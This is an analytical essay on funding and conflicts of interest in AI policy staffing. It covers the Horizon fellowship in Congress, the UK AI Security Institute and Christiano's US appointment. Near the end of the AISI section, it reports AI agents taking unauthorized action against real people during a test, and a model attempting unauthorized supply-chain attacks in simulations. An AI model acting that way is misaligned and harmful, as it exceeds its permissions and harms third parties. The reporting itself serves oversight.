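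Horizon defines expertise broadly. It tells applicants that it values ability and knowledge above formal credentials, and it accepts "deep self-study" as evidence. Past fellows include engineers and data scientists, but also historians, lawyers and doctors. One fellow, Jack Titus, had degrees in philosophy and economics and taught high school philosophy in Austin before working on AI policy at a think tank, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jack Titus*. Such people may be very good at policy work, but supporters who defend Horizon as a source of scarce technical knowledge are describing only some of its fellows.

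Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs when their fellowships ended. Supporters can cite this as evidence that the programme starts careers in public service, while critics can argue that a donor who pays for one year may influence who holds a post for many more. The figure does not show how many alumni went to AI companies, since a job on a company's policy team could count as a policy job.

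### What Politico found in 2023

In October 2023, Politico reported that the three senators leading then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The senators were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

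Politico found out less about what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy had written on its website that they would take part in "drafting legislation" and in educating members and colleagues about technology. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. A spokesperson for Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow was a biosecurity specialist with limited involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, and had since joined the permanent staff. Rounds's office did not reply.

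Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's Horizon fellow was helping with his plan to license AI developers, and said only that the senator made his own decisions. This placement had the most obvious potential conflict, because OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licensing. The office could easily have said that the fellow was not involved in the plan if it was confident of that.

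Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, in which the funder said it was open to applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It added that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's own page about the fellowship did not include this language. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both say they do not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk.

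The document does not prove that they did, because people can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing that AI may kill everyone. A pandemic specialist with no view on AI would qualify. But the document does suggest that the funder hoped to draw on people who shared its priorities, and a programme can do that by choosing where to advertise. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", and an earlier call, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Horizon's calls also reach ordinary university careers offices. Horizon does not appear to have published figures on how successful applicants heard of the programme, which would show how much where it advertises matters.

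### Four critics and the replies

Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO told Politico that fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain, and he described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits a fellow who came straight from OpenAI better than it fits the others, whose salaries came from a philanthropic funder with ties to AI companies. Zwetsloot denied that the programme pursues policy goals, and the host offices said that their own members and senior staff were in charge. Even if both replies are accurate, Stretton has a point, because an aide who writes the first draft or the briefing note affects the choices that reach the senator. But Congress would still face outside influence without the fellows, and Zwetsloot's better argument is that corporate lobbyists easily overpower offices without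 specialists.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Horizon's position between the funder and the fellows looked like an attempt to hide the connection. He imagined the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a nominally separate foundation to pay for foreign-policy staff in Congress. Levine answered that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot agreed, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from its first funder. Horizon did publish its fellows' names and backgrounds, which is more than a front organization would do, but Skaggs has the stronger argument because independence is hard to judge without knowing who pays. Tax filings have since disclosed only part of that information.

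Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who fears that talk of extinction will crowd out rules on present harms, also criticized the network's members as "so homogenous in their ideology." She said this made them better coordinated than the civil rights and consumer groups on the other side. Those groups had held their own Capitol Hill briefing a few weeks earlier, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but they had much less funding.

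Zwetsloot replies that fellows hold a range of views about existential danger, and some evidence supports this. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls. The newspaper also found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and heavy regulation. The essays are better evidence than the source, who had reason to defend the institute. Fellows' assignments have varied too. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they included auditing AI tools for equity, which is close to what Raji wants Congress to care about, and that one fellow had helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. This evidence doesn't show how common each view is among the fellows, and neither Horizon nor its critics have published a survey that could.

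In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also recruited Horizon fellows. In 2026 Horizon ran a workshop on AI and security with the Foundation for American Innovation. Many past participants had gone on to other programmes run by the two organizations, including the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). This evidence counts against the idea that Horizon is a Democratic operation, but it has little bearing on Raji's complaint, since Republicans and Democrats can share the same fears about AI.

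Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress takes up technology so rarely that there may be only "one shot" at AI legislation. He said a network focused on speculative disasters could use up that chance. He also thought the funding was hidden from the lawmakers it might influence. Levine replied that Open Philanthropy funds many people who do not share its concerns about catastrophe. A RAND spokesman said analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

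Three years later, the prediction looks half right. Congress returned to AI repeatedly, so the autumn of 2023 was not the only chance. But the bills closest to passing in December 2026 concerned chips and China, not bias or privacy. It is hard to say whether Horizon's fellows influenced that emphasis, because rivalry with China would have attracted Congress's attention anyway.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

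The Washington Examiner found two fellows in Horizon's own profiles who had worked on chip exports. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that writes the controls, studied whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to continue working in government. Many effective altruists favour such controls, so the fellows' work in this area coincided with the aims of the movement around their funder.

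The chip bill from Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, is a more prominent but less certain case. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Washington Examiner dates the bill to August 2025. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Banks and Warren submitted it on 2 September as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

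The fellow's role in the bill is unknown. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked, and no draft, email or statement linking the fellow to the text has become public. Buchanan's White House agreement became public through freedom of information law, which does not apply to Congress. The timing is consistent with the fellow having suggested the bill, checked its technical definitions, or spent the year on something else.

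Banks also had his own reasons for the bill, which he presented as a way to put American buyers ahead of foreign adversaries. It attracted senators with little in common. When he introduced it as a separate bill on 6 November, his first cosponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Warren, Schumer and Chris Coons, according to his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025). A fellow might have helped write the bill but could hardly have brought those senators together.

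The bill would have favoured American companies that buy large numbers of chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The bill's potential commercial benefit to companies linked to Horizon's first donor is weak evidence of motive, because almost any limit on chip sales to China helps American AI developers.

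The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, despite White House objections. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House version of the defence bill did not contain it, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million, more than Horizon's total spending in 2023, and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him over the measure.

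Part of the idea survived in a rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2026. Companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, or weaker ones, to China must certify that American supply is sufficient and that the sales will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Banks says the rule incorporated his bill's core principles, but he leaves out its main effect, which was to make the sales easier, as described in Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, and now they would judge each application separately.

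Senator Jim Banks then tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in spring 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of lesser chips would not reduce American supply, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had yet to vote on the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

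The chip bills also drew accusations about staff. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for chip exports. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), Sacks endorsed an attack on the bill posted by a social media user who also alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had sponsored the bill with 15 other Republicans, and said its final text drew partly on technical assistance from the Trump administration. Outside experts may well have helped too, but their help alone would not explain a vote of 42 to 2.

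### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation. He suspected that agencies had carried out Biden's executive order on AI with staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and paid by outsiders. As a result, he wrote, large technology companies were influencing AI policy "from the inside" and pursuing an anti-competitive agenda. He cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

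Cruz asked each agency to list everyone working there under the Act or a similar scheme, with their titles, offices, duties and written agreements. He also asked for details of everyone hired for AI work since October 2023, and of existing staff who had taken on AI duties or moved to them full-time. The deadline was 15 July. His staff had already asked the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation about the matter and received no response. None of the four agencies appears to have published a reply. Axios' *Scoop* suggested that a Republican victory in that year's Senate elections could lead to a long investigation. The Republicans won and Cruz became chairman, but he later investigated a different AI nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, over its use of federal grants.

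The requests were reasonable, because the public lacks a list of borrowed staff with their duties and agreements, and the agencies could have settled much of the argument by publishing one. The accusations, which the committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, went further than the evidence. Cruz named two wealthy individuals, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, as the funders, and he cited no case of a technology company paying an official's salary.

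Other details fit his theory poorly. He described borrowed staff as free to the agencies, yet complained that the National Science Foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 of them. He argued that agencies must have had outside help to meet the order's deadlines, but a footnote in his letter to the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that the order set no deadlines for independent agencies such as the commission. His own committee had hosted a Horizon fellow and hired that person permanently when Democrats controlled it.

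### How Horizon differs from other programmes

In response to Politico's questions, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress. They named TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose fellows come from across the sciences. The comparison is fair for the basic arrangement, in which an outside organization selects specialists whom Congress does not pay.

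TechCongress also works with both parties. Its January 2025 group included one fellow with Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and another with the House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. TechCongress fellows cover a broader range of subjects than Horizon's. Schakowsky's fellow handled consumer privacy, self-driving cars and AI in healthcare, and a fellow in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* listed scams and market competition among his interests. But the programmes overlap. Young's office, which had a Horizon fellow for biosecurity, also took a TechCongress fellow to work on AI and national security, according to TechCongress' *Meet Evan DiPetrillo*.

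AAAS has also had transparency problems, having acted as the intermediary between a Senate fellow and the industry group that paid for the fellowship. Horizon differs in combining a narrow field with a dominant early donor that has strong views about that field. Horizon has also given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to tax data collected by the database Impala. These sums are modest, but they make the two programmes less useful as independent examples of normal practice.

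Venkatasubramanian preferred to compare Horizon with Eric Schmidt, whose money helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration. He called Horizon "the same playbook". In both cases, a technology billionaire funds people in public posts through a nonprofit. The selection process seems to differ, though. Officials in the White House science office reportedly had Marc Aidinoff in mind and found Schmidt's organization to fund him. Horizon holds an open competition, and its fellows then have to persuade an office to take them. Schmidt was also heavily involved in the administration's AI policies.

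The two networks share at least one institution, the Federation of American Scientists. Aidinoff entered the White House through the federation, which also hosted Titus during his Horizon fellowship. In Impala's data, it is the largest recipient of grants from Horizon, with $544,000.

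## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, hires AI specialists directly and pays them with public money, whereas Horizon's fellows work in American public offices on private money. Critics of AISI therefore object to who got the jobs and what those people persuaded ministers to worry about, rather than to who pays the staff. In the autumn of 2023, journalists argued that a network with ties to effective altruism had turned British policy towards extreme risks. The order of events supports only part of this claim. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already changed policy when the investor Ian Hogarth, a prominent target of the criticism, took office, but Hogarth's arrival probably did change what the new body worked on.

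### From taskforce to institute

The government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023 with £100 million, at first to help Britain build its own AI. Hogarth became chair in June, with Matt Clifford, another technology investor, among the advisers. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the industry's term for the most capable models. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute.

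The AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a Labour government. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Sims, writing in Security Matters magazine, quoted Hogarth as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. As part of the change, the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse and began working more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, warned that superficial checks could lead to military uses of AI being declared safe too early.

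The institute moved again in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the institute under the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganizations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

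Most of the senior posts changed hands in the year or so before December 2026.

| Post | Earlier holders | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, since June 2023 | Hogarth, still in post in July |
| Director | Ollie Ilott, a civil servant; then Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ | Henry de Zoete, since August |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung, from spring 2024 | Leung stepped back at the end of September and became vice-chair |
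| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Irving announced during 2026 that he was leaving but would stay as an adviser |
| Prime minister's AI adviser | Matt Clifford, until July 2025; then Leung | Leung stepped back at the end of September; the government promised a successor "in due course" |

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described Beaumont's arrival in 2025 as a sign that national security had become the priority. He returned to GCHQ in 2026, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer the same year, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed a public letter to Burnham as the institute's directors. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

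### Recruitment, pay and budget

On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government". It has combined backing from the prime minister's office with unusually high pay for the public sector, large amounts of computing power and freedom to hire from outside the civil service. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. That is roughly what Horizon pays a senior fellow and far more than most civil servants earn, but many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty".

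The AI Security Institute added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024, according to progress reports on its *Updates on AISI's work* page. By mid-2026 it had over 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. The New York Times report put the whole workforce at roughly 100, a figure that probably excludes policy and operations staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth over two years "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

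The institute's annual budget is £66 million. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government committed £240 million in 2025 and that the American counterpart gets about $10 million a year. The New York Times report puts the institute's total public backing at £360 million. Britain's government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years of the current budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These totals seem to cover different periods, so they should not be added together. The institute also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

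The institute's researchers came from the AI world, but several of the people who ran it came from Whitehall or party politics. Ilott had worked in the prime minister's private office and on the government's COVID taskforce (official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). Burnikell, head of safety in the original AI taskforce, had also worked on COVID and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees (government page, *Nate Burnikell*). De Zoete had advised a Conservative education secretary and been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). These are familiar routes into British government, so it is hard to describe the whole institute as one movement's project.

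### What Hogarth had to sell

Hogarth had invested in several of the companies that the taskforce would deal with. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the agreement he made with the department's top civil servant when he became chair. It identifies four holdings that fell directly within the taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic
- Conjecture, an AI safety company
- Lakera, which works on AI security
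- Stability AI, best known for image generators

He sold his shares in the first three. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it out of scope.

The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair. Without that clause, he could have profited from any rise in value between his appointment and the sale, including a rise that his own decisions had helped to cause. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. An early stake would not have grown quite as fast, because later share issues dilute earlier ones, but he still gave up a great deal. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times.

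The terms also barred him from taking part in procurement decisions where he had a financial interest in the company, and from sharing non-public information from his work as chair with outside interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but had to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He could have no direct economic interest in those companies except as a minority passive investor in a pooled fund.

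Hogarth had to give up the gains, a stricter remedy than in most of the American cases. US law lets many officials keep a holding if they stay out of decisions that affect it. The terms are also public, though the size of the stakes and the names of the buyers are not.

The agreement is weaker on scope. The department decided which investments related to the institute's work, and the declaration does not list the other interests it cleared, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. The investments that are relevant can also change as the institute's work changes. In 2023 Politico listed Helsing, a defence AI company, among Hogarth's past investments, and the declaration does not mention it. Defence may have seemed remote from the taskforce's work that year, but much less so by 2025, when the institute was working with the military's science laboratory. Nothing suggests that Hogarth broke the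 agreement. A published list of the cleared holdings would let others check whether the agreement still covered the right companies.

### Irving and Leung

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the institute as a research director. He accepted the job in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work close to policy was especially short of senior people. Safety work inside a company had also made him uneasy, because it tends to speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. He thought most people at the companies meant well, but market pressure kept pushing them to put speed ahead of caution.

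At first, Irving spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. By 2026, about 80% went to wider advice across the research teams. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) gives his reason for leaving as a family move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he plans to start a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

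When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on groupthink at the companies. If working at a company had biased him in its favour, his time in government seems to have reduced that bias. His next job raises a smaller conflict of interest, because the institute runs a fund for alignment research, which had £27 million by February 2026. If his nonprofit applied, he would need to stay out of any advice on the grants.

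Jade Leung's career fits the critics' description more closely. She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched catastrophic risks. She then led governance work at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reports that she left OpenAI in 2023 to become the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. The institute's progress report dates that appointment to spring 2024, so she may have joined in another role first.

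From August 2025 Jade Leung split her time between the institute and the prime minister's office. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) gave her the task of helping Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. A minister later credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with setting up zones for AI investment. She was therefore helping to run the body that looks for faults in AI companies' models while advising on how to attract AI investment. The two jobs can conflict even if the person holding them has no financial stake. The announcement did not mention whether she still held any interest in OpenAI, or what she would do if a decision affected it. Hogarth's published terms would be a good model for former employees, who often hold shares in the companies they leave.

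Jade Leung gave up both full-time roles in September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would also advise the AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

Two less senior officials also left for nonprofits. Antony Declercq, who led the institute's work on designing AI security regulation, joined RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. The strategist Brigit Goebelbecker became head of the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of the four left government for an AI company, and neither did Matheny or Buchanan, but four careers are too few to establish a pattern among more than 100 staff.

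### Who changed Sunak's mind?

Laurie Clarke made the best-known accusation in a September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. That March, a government white paper had dismissed existential risk from AI as high impact but low probability. Within six months, Sunak was speaking about existential risk and preparing an international summit on AI safety. Clarke attributed much of this change to government advisers who sympathized with effective altruism and to AI companies with ties to the movement.

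There was good evidence of overlap between the taskforce and the effective altruism (EA) movement. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organizations had received money from donors in the movement. David Krueger, one of its first two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent". Someone had posted the taskforce's job advertisement on the movement's main online forum. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, called the focus on extreme risk "a really dangerous distraction" from harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

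In October, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit. It put Krueger's total funding from the movement at about $2.3 million. It also noted that Paul Christiano, another adviser, had worked at OpenAI, and that Google had given $10 million to the research institute run by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The Citizens fairly complained that the department, which had promised that all appointees would follow its conflict-of-interest policy, did not answer when asked what this meant in practice. The Google money fits the article's theory less well, because a technology company's grant to a university research institute is a different kind of influence from a charitable movement's funding.

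The overlap between these people and donors does not settle whether they caused the change. There were three other plausible causes. One was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in mid-March 2023. Both came out before the white paper was published at the end of March, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. But officials write white papers over many months, and public alarm about chatbots peaked only after publication. A prime minister reading the news in April and May had reasons for concern that officials had lacked for most of the drafting.

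Company leaders also spoke to Sunak directly. The New York Times report traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them warning that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic, which may bias his account, but the account still gives critics little reassurance. If the heads of three AI companies persuaded him, the influence came from firms he might have regulated.

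The third possible cause was a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives in May 2023, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced his summit in June, when policymakers "were in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so the movement's money played a part. But many of the signatories had not been paid by any donor, and anyone could dispute the statement because it was public.

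The timing is the strongest evidence against the idea that insiders steered the prime minister. Sunak announced the summit in early June, before Hogarth's term as chair began on 12 June. Hogarth's widely read Financial Times essay that April, about the race to build "God-like AI", may have influenced ministers. But he wrote it as an investor, and his appointment looks more like a result of Sunak's new interest than its cause. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Clarke that his colleagues had lobbied the government for years and had probably not got any better at it, and that he just thought "the world's gotten worse".

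The taskforce itself is better evidence for the critics. Ministers had intended it to develop British AI, but it put safety first after Hogarth arrived. He recruited people who shared that priority, some of whom had connections to the same funders. By October, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). Advisers could well have shaped that wording, though I know of no public record of who wrote it.

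One idea from the network, licensing the most powerful AI models, reached Downing Street but had not been adopted by May 2026. In July 2023, researchers from GovAI, another think tank and several AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which explored the idea. That think tank presented the paper to Sunak's advisers, and Leung, a co-author, was advising the prime minister two years later. Despite this access, the institute still had no regulatory power by then and no licensing scheme to run.

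### What the expertise changed

Irving says that in his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul commitments, in which leading AI companies promised in May 2024 to publish plans for managing severe risks. The wording matters because a company can satisfy a badly defined promise without changing anything. He does not say which words he changed, so his account shows that officials used his expertise but not how much difference it made. He adds that much of the institute's influence happens behind the scenes, which outsiders have to take on trust.

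Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held back a general release over fears about its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement. It tested whether the model could break into simulated systems. Mythos did better than earlier models on short hacking exercises and significantly better on attacks that required many steps in sequence. One simulated attack on a corporate network involves 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. AISI found that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

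This gave governments a check on Anthropic's account of its own product. A company may exaggerate a model's powers to attract customers or play them down to avoid rules, and few ministries could have detected either. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The results also bear on the 2023 dispute. Hogarth had named AI-powered cyber-attacks and engineered viruses among his main worries when critics were calling such dangers speculative. His worry about cyber-attacks now looks well founded, though Aitken could still reply that bias and privacy deserved more of the money.

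The institute has also published findings unfavorable to the companies. Its staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In September 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such findings would probably be rare if former employees were protecting their old firms. But the staff can also make serious mistakes. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under the institute's control took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and then tightened the security of its tests.

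The institute's dependence on AI companies is a more lasting problem than its staff's old jobs. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid offending them, whoever works there. Its researchers also do not learn how the top models are trained. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release while giving access to similar American organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never left the institute out before and had not explained the decision. British officials suspected growing protectionism among American developers.

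Parliament has had trouble getting its own access to the institute. That same month, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet the committee, and had then offered a date when the committee's members were away.

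## Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

Paul Christiano tested advanced models for the American government, much as Geoffrey Irving did for the British one. Both had spent years on safety research at AI companies. Christiano's appointment in 2024 met more hostility than Irving's, and government scientists reportedly threatened to resign over it. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which brings him closer than Irving, Matheny or Buchanan to the move into industry that the capture hypothesis predicts. He was well qualified for the government post, and no public evidence shows that he favoured OpenAI while he held it. Much less is known about how the Commerce Department came to hire him.

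### A new institute in an old measurement agency

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to help carry out Biden's executive order. Its task was to write technical guidance on AI risks and fund outside safety research, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its first chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The following month, Senator Schumer announced a first budget of up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Britain had given its taskforce.

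NIST specializes in measurement, and its scientists are used to tracing readings back to an accepted standard. No such standard exists for the dangerous abilities of a language model. If a model does badly on questions about biological weapons, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. People who have spent years getting models to show what they can do are better able to tell which, and NIST had little reason to employ them before 2023. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory" for the agency.

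Members of the House Science Committee had doubts about the field that would supply these people. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats, led by the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They wrote that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush the work.

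The letter also raised the members' concern that the institute might fund outside organizations whose research would not be transparent, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They asked for a briefing and said they expected recipients to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. According to VentureBeat, the dispute centred on a possible grant to RAND, and NIST had not announced a competition for its planned grants.

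This is a better criticism than most in the wider dispute, because it concerns the quality of the research and members of both parties signed the letter. Researchers in a small field who mainly cite one another can mistake agreement for confirmation. But the letter put NIST in a difficult position, because many of the people with practical experience testing models for dangerous abilities came from that field.

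Paul Christiano has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made ChatGPT possible. In this method, people pick the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

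Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment. He also started a project to test companies' models from the outside, and it is now part of METR, a leading independent evaluator. He had long ties to Open Philanthropy and had advised Britain's AI taskforce.

### The reported threats to resign

In March 2024, before the department had announced anything, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. VentureBeat cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, but did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat.

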